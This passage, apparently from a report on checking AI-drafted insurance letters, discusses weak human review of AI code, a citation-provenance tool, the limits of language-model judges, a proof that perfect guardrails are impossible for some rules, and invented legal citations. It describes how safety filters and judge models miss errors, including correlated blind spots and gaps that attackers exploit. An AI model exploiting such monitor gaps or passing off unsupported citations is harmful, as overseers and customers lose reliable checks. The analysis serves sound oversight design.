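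This was one company with generous AI budgets, but studies of other projects also find weak review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

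### Sources a model cites for its own answers

Tools could reduce this work for reviewers. If the model cites the sentences that support its answer, a reviewer can read those instead of the whole file, provided the model cites the right ones.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested whether a model's citations supported its answers. They used five sets of 500 questions, each paired with a document such as a scientific paper or legal contract. They asked a model to answer from the document and then list the sentences it had relied on, and then asked the question again with only those sentences. A citation failed if the model no longer gave an equivalent answer.

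Lin and colleagues write that roughly half of the citations failed, but the average failure rates they report are mostly lower: 35% for GPT-4o-mini, 26% for GPT-4o and 47% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. When a citation fails, the reviewer has to go back to the full document. The answer may still be right, since the model may have used sentences it didn't list.

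The researchers built a program called BLIP that divides the document into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance, and tests them to find a small group that reproduces the answer. It then removes sentences until taking out any one more would change the answer. On the five question sets, the remaining passage averaged 3% to 12% of the document, and finding it cost slightly more than asking the original question. Eight people rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search. The study didn't measure whether BLIP's passages helped people catch more wrong answers.

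A passage can reproduce an answer without justifying it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when a paper came out, and a passage contains the right year only because it cites a different paper from that year. The problem is worse in the burst-pipe draft, because the repair invoice alone would probably reproduce "pay £4,200", so BLIP could leave out the page with the excess. A reviewer who read only the selected passage would then see the sum confirmed. The insurer should therefore show the excess next to the draft, whatever the model cites.

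### Models that judge other models

BLIP uses a language model to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues tested five models as such judges on 2,000 pairs of texts that already had correct labels. Accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 96.8%, averaging about 94%, and depended more on the model than on the wording of the instructions. BLIP's guarantee that a passage reproduces the answer therefore depends on the judge's accuracy whenever the wording differs.

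Comparing two sentences is much easier than deciding whether a claim decision is right. The safety filter in the enclave experiment described earlier, also a language model, caught only 54% of unsafe content. But suppose the insurer had a judge that was right 94% of the time on both good and bad drafts. If 10 of 1,000 drafts were wrong, it would flag about nine of them and about 59 correct ones. Only about one flag in seven would mark a real error, and reviewers might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

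The calculation also assumes that the judge is as accurate on drafts the drafting model got wrong as on any others. Two models from the same family may have learned from similar data and may miss the same errors. Suppose 20 drafts are wrong, and in 10 of them the drafting model missed the excess because of an unusual page layout. A judge whose errors were independent of the drafting model's would catch about 19 of the 20. If the same layout always misled the judge, it would catch only about nine, even though its accuracy on ordinary drafts would be just as high.

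The accuracy figures from Lin and colleagues don't measure this, because the judges weren't marking mistakes made by related models. A judge from another company may miss fewer of the same errors as the model that wrote the drafts, but the insurer should test that too. It could start with the 20 wrong drafts from its trial on 2,000 old claims. Even if the judge caught 18 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, so the insurer would need more examples before relying on the judge.

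### The limit on perfect filters

Better judges and filters would reduce these errors, but for some rules no filter can be perfect. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite string of characters. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the rule forbids it.

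If the model can produce every string, a perfect filter must classify every string correctly. For some rules, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this. The classic example is deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running. Suppose a rule forbids any program that would delete a customer's files. Someone could write a program that runs a calculation and deletes the files only if the calculation finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine in advance whether any such calculation finishes, which no algorithm can always do.

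For a rule like this, every filter, including a language model, misclassifies infinitely many outputs. A filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

The condition matters because real services limit the length of an answer. With at most 1,000 tokens, there are finitely many possible letters, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although the proof doesn't show how to build it. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter fails in practice, since all of the filter's mistakes could be on strings that no customer will ever see.

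Many useful rules can be enforced exactly. A program can check for a list of banned phrases or that the payment equals the invoice minus the excess. Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can enforce a rule about actions exactly if it can observe and stop every action. The payment program could therefore block every payment above £1,000 that lacks an approval, regardless of the letter's content. A rule that letters must not be misleading is much harder to enforce, partly because "misleading" is hard to define. For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating how many errors are acceptable, under what conditions of use, and against what kind of attacker.

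Attackers matter because a filter's average error rate can look excellent while a few people exploit its gaps. If one request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the insurer £20,000, the expected loss is £1 per request, even if the filter never fails with honest customers.

### Invented citations in court

Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who filed AI-generated documents that cited invented cases. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the courts treated these filings as professional failures to check the documents, not as excusable mistakes by a tool.

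A complete output record wouldn't have prevented the filings, because it doesn't show whether a cited case exists. Other controls differ in what they could catch:

| Control | An invented case | A real case that doesn't support the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the model version and settings | No | No |
| General warning about AI errors | Probably not | Probably not |
| Second model with no access to a case database | Unreliable | Unreliable |
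| Automatic lookup of every citation | Yes, if the database is complete | No |
| Lawyer finds and reads the cited case | Yes | Usually |

Looking up each citation in a case database is the easiest control that would have stopped the invented cases. A law firm's software could block a filing until every citation matches an entry, which would work even if no one found the fluent text suspicious. A lawyer would still have to read the cases, but wouldn't waste time on ones that don't exist.

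In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues also discuss, the airline argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was on another page of the site. Comparing the chatbot's answer with that page before sending it could have caught the error. The insurer could check its letters against the policy in the same way.
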